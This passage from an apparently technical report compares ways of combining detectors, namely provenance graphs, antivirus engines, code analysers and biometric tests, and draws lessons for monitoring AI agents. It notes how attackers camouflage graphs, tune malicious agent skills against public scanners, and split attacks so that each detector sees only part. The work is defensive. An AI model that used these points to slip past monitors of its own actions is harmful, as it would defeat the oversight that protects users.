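An attacker can also add harmless events to make the graph look normal. When the researchers added between 1,000 and 5,000 of these events, ProvFusion's detections fell from 24 nodes to 22 and its false alarms rose from 9 to 34. This camouflage was designed to fool detectors that judge larger parts of the graph, so an attacker who targeted ProvFusion might do better.

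The system also covers only one computer at a time, and it discards the order and timing of events between two nodes. It could therefore underestimate an attack that is unusual only in its sequence, such as slow data theft mixed with legitimate access.

These results are hard to transfer to AI agents, partly because unusual behaviour is weaker evidence of an attack when it comes from an agent. ProvFusion learns what is normal for a computer, and a web server does much the same thing every day. A coding agent, however, may install a program it has never used before because a user asked for it. Falco's default rules, which flagged every agent session that King and colleagues recorded, failed for a similar reason.

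The graph also doesn't show cause and effect inside the model. If one process reads 50 files and then sends a message, the operating system records 51 events but not which file influenced the message. Every file the agent has read is therefore a possible cause of everything it does afterwards. To narrow this down, a defence needs evidence from the agent itself, such as the contents of its tool calls.

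### How many antivirus engines should agree?

Services such as VirusTotal send a file to dozens of antivirus engines and report every verdict. Researchers who need a single answer usually label the file malicious if at least a chosen number of engines flag it, and setting that number to one combines the engines by union.

With many engines, slightly raising the number that must flag a file can remove most false alarms without losing many detections. Suppose 60 independent engines each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and a 10% chance of recognising a new piece of malware. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, the combined false positive rate is about 5.8% and the detection rate is about 99.8%. Requiring two flags lowers the false positive rate to about 0.17% and the detection rate to about 98.6%.

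| Engines required | Malware caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 0.003% |

The union of all 60 engines is a poor choice here, because requiring a second engine to agree cuts false alarms by a factor of 34 and loses about 1% of the malware. In Gosmar and Dahl's experiment, which had only three detectors, a majority vote lost a far larger share of detections.

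Real anti-malware engines are not independent. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked the verdicts of 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year and found groups of engines whose verdicts were strongly correlated. Five alarms from such a group may carry little more information than one. They also found that engines other researchers had picked as trustworthy did not always perform well, but that requiring a sensible minimum number of engines to flag a file made its label more stable over time.

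Weighting the engines' verdicts works better than counting how many engines flag a file. *Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) tested this on about 280,000 files, using later verdicts to decide which were malicious. At an FPR of 0.1%, requiring a minimum number of engines to flag a file caught at most 60% of the malware. A model that learned a weight for each engine from only 100 labelled files caught 80%. As in Chair and Varshney's rule, an alarm from a reliable detector counts for more.

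The field also provides some of the best evidence that diverse detectors help. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-the-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) tested 32 products on 1,599 pieces of malware collected by honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. When two products were paired and an alarm from either one counted, the pair caught substantially more malware than single products. Because every sample was malicious, the study did not measure how many false alarms the second product added.

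Antivirus engines have two advantages that detectors for AI agents lack. Each engine in a union receives the whole file rather than part of it. Security companies also keep analysing a file after it first appears, so engines that missed it can start detecting it within days or weeks, whereas an agent may install a skill and follow its instructions within a minute. But antivirus engines are designed to recognise malicious programs, not persuasive text, which helps explain why VirusTotal missed most of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

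### Unions of program analysers

Program analysers search code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Developers often run several, since each one knows different kinds of mistake.

*Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) tested nine analysers on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. On a small set of contracts with 115 known vulnerabilities, the best analyser found 27% of the vulnerabilities and all nine together found 42%. At least one analyser reported a vulnerability in 97% of more than 47,000 real contracts.

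The union of the tools flagged 97% of the contracts and still missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities. The 97% is not a false positive rate, because some of the flagged contracts were presumably vulnerable, but warnings on almost every contract don't help anyone decide which to examine. Requiring the tools to agree would not have solved this either, because four or more of them rarely found the same vulnerability.

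*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analysers on 27 projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. Single analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining analysers reduced this to between 30% and 69%, but flagged another 15% of all functions. The share of vulnerabilities caught and the share of functions flagged rose by similar amounts. When very few functions are vulnerable, nearly all the extra warnings are false.

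Developers may still accept that trade-off, because they can examine warnings before they release the program and need to do so only once per version. An alarm about an agent's action may need an answer while the agent waits. The coding mistakes in these studies were also accidental, whereas an attacker can run the same public scanners on a malicious skill before publishing it and adjust the skill to get past them.

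### When a strong test is better alone

Biometric systems identify people by features such as fingerprints or iris patterns. They make two kinds of error. A false accept lets in an impostor, and a false reject turns away the right person.

Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* shows that two tests are not always better than one. His earlier report, *Biometric Decision Landscapes* (2000), also considers the consequences of combining tests. His example in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* uses two tests that err independently. The weak test makes each kind of error 1% of the time, and the strong test makes each kind 0.1% of the time.

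Under an OR rule, a person gets in by passing either test. A false reject then requires both tests to fail, so its probability is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. A false accept requires only one mistake, so its probability is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or 0.01099. Under an AND rule, a person must pass both tests, and the two probabilities change places. With 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the errors are:

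| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| OR: pass either test | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |
| AND: pass both tests | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |

Either combination makes 5.5 times as many errors as the strong test alone. One kind of error almost disappears, but the other becomes more common than with the weak test alone.

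If a rejection counts as an alarm, the AND rule is a union. It rejects anyone who fails either test, just as a union flags an item if any detector fires. The 1,099 false rejects correspond to a union's false alarms.

The total weights both errors equally, which is more suitable for comparing tests than for protecting a bank vault, where a false accept can do much more harm than a false reject. Compared with the strong test alone, the AND rule prevents 99 false accepts and adds 999 false rejects, so it is worthwhile if a false accept is more than about ten times as bad as a false reject. If there were only one impostor for every 1,000 genuine users, a false accept would have to be about 10,000 times as bad.

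The result also depends on the thresholds. Both tests in the example operate where their false accept and false reject rates are equal, and Daugman explains that combining them can help if the weak test's threshold moves. For the OR rule, he says the weak test's false accept rate must be below twice the strong test's error rate, or 0.2% here. That condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the weak test has a false accept rate of 0.15% and a false reject rate of 5%, the combination makes about 250 false accepts and 5 false rejects, more than the strong test's 200 errors alone.

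His equations require the weak test's false accept rate to be slightly below the strong test's, or just under 0.1%, if the strong test is unchanged. At 0.05%, with a false reject rate of 9%, the OR rule makes about 150 false accepts and 9 false rejects. The weak test now rejects many more genuine users by itself, but that hardly matters because the strong test accepts nearly all of them.

Two equally strong tests are easier to combine. Daugman's iris recognition method measures the share of bits that differ between two iris codes. If a person must match with both eyes, the system can accept codes that differ in up to 38% of their bits. Genuine users then pass more often, and the chance that an impostor matches with both eyes remains extremely small.

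### Adding scores instead of verdicts

Daugman limits his argument to combining decisions and notes that systems can also combine measurements or similarity scores. His example comes out very differently if the system adds the scores. Suppose each test's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for impostors and genuine users. To produce error rates of 1% and 0.1%, the averages for the two groups must be 4.65 standard deviations apart on the weak test and 6.18 apart on the strong one. If the tests are independent, the best weighted sum separates the groups by:

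√(4.65² + 6.18²) = 7.74 standard deviations

With the threshold halfway between the groups, the fused test makes about 11 errors in 200,000, compared with 200 for the strong test alone and 1,100 for either combination of verdicts. A plain sum of the two scores, each measured in standard deviations, makes about 13. The weak test is therefore useful when its score is counted. It harms the result in Daugman's example because only the verdicts are combined, so barely failing the weak test can outweigh easily passing the strong one.

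Experiments support the general point, though real scores are rarely so well behaved. A literature review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concludes that fused scores distinguish people much better than single scores do. It cites a 1998 comparison of ways to combine frontal face, face profile and voice data from 37 people. Adding the estimated probabilities worked better than multiplying them, taking the highest, lowest or median value, or using a majority vote.

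In NIST's *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, combining the scores from several images of each fingerprint reduced false rejects by 45% to 73%. This gain came from repeating the same kind of test, without adding a different kind. A second image can show part of the finger that was missing or smudged in the first.

Score fusion works well in biometrics because every score is already good evidence of whether two samples come from the same person. Developers can also collect plenty of matching and non-matching pairs by comparing samples from the same person and from different people. Detectors for AI agents may have neither advantage. If each detector reads only part of an attack, as with the presentation skill, all the scores may be low, and adding them can't show how the parts work together.
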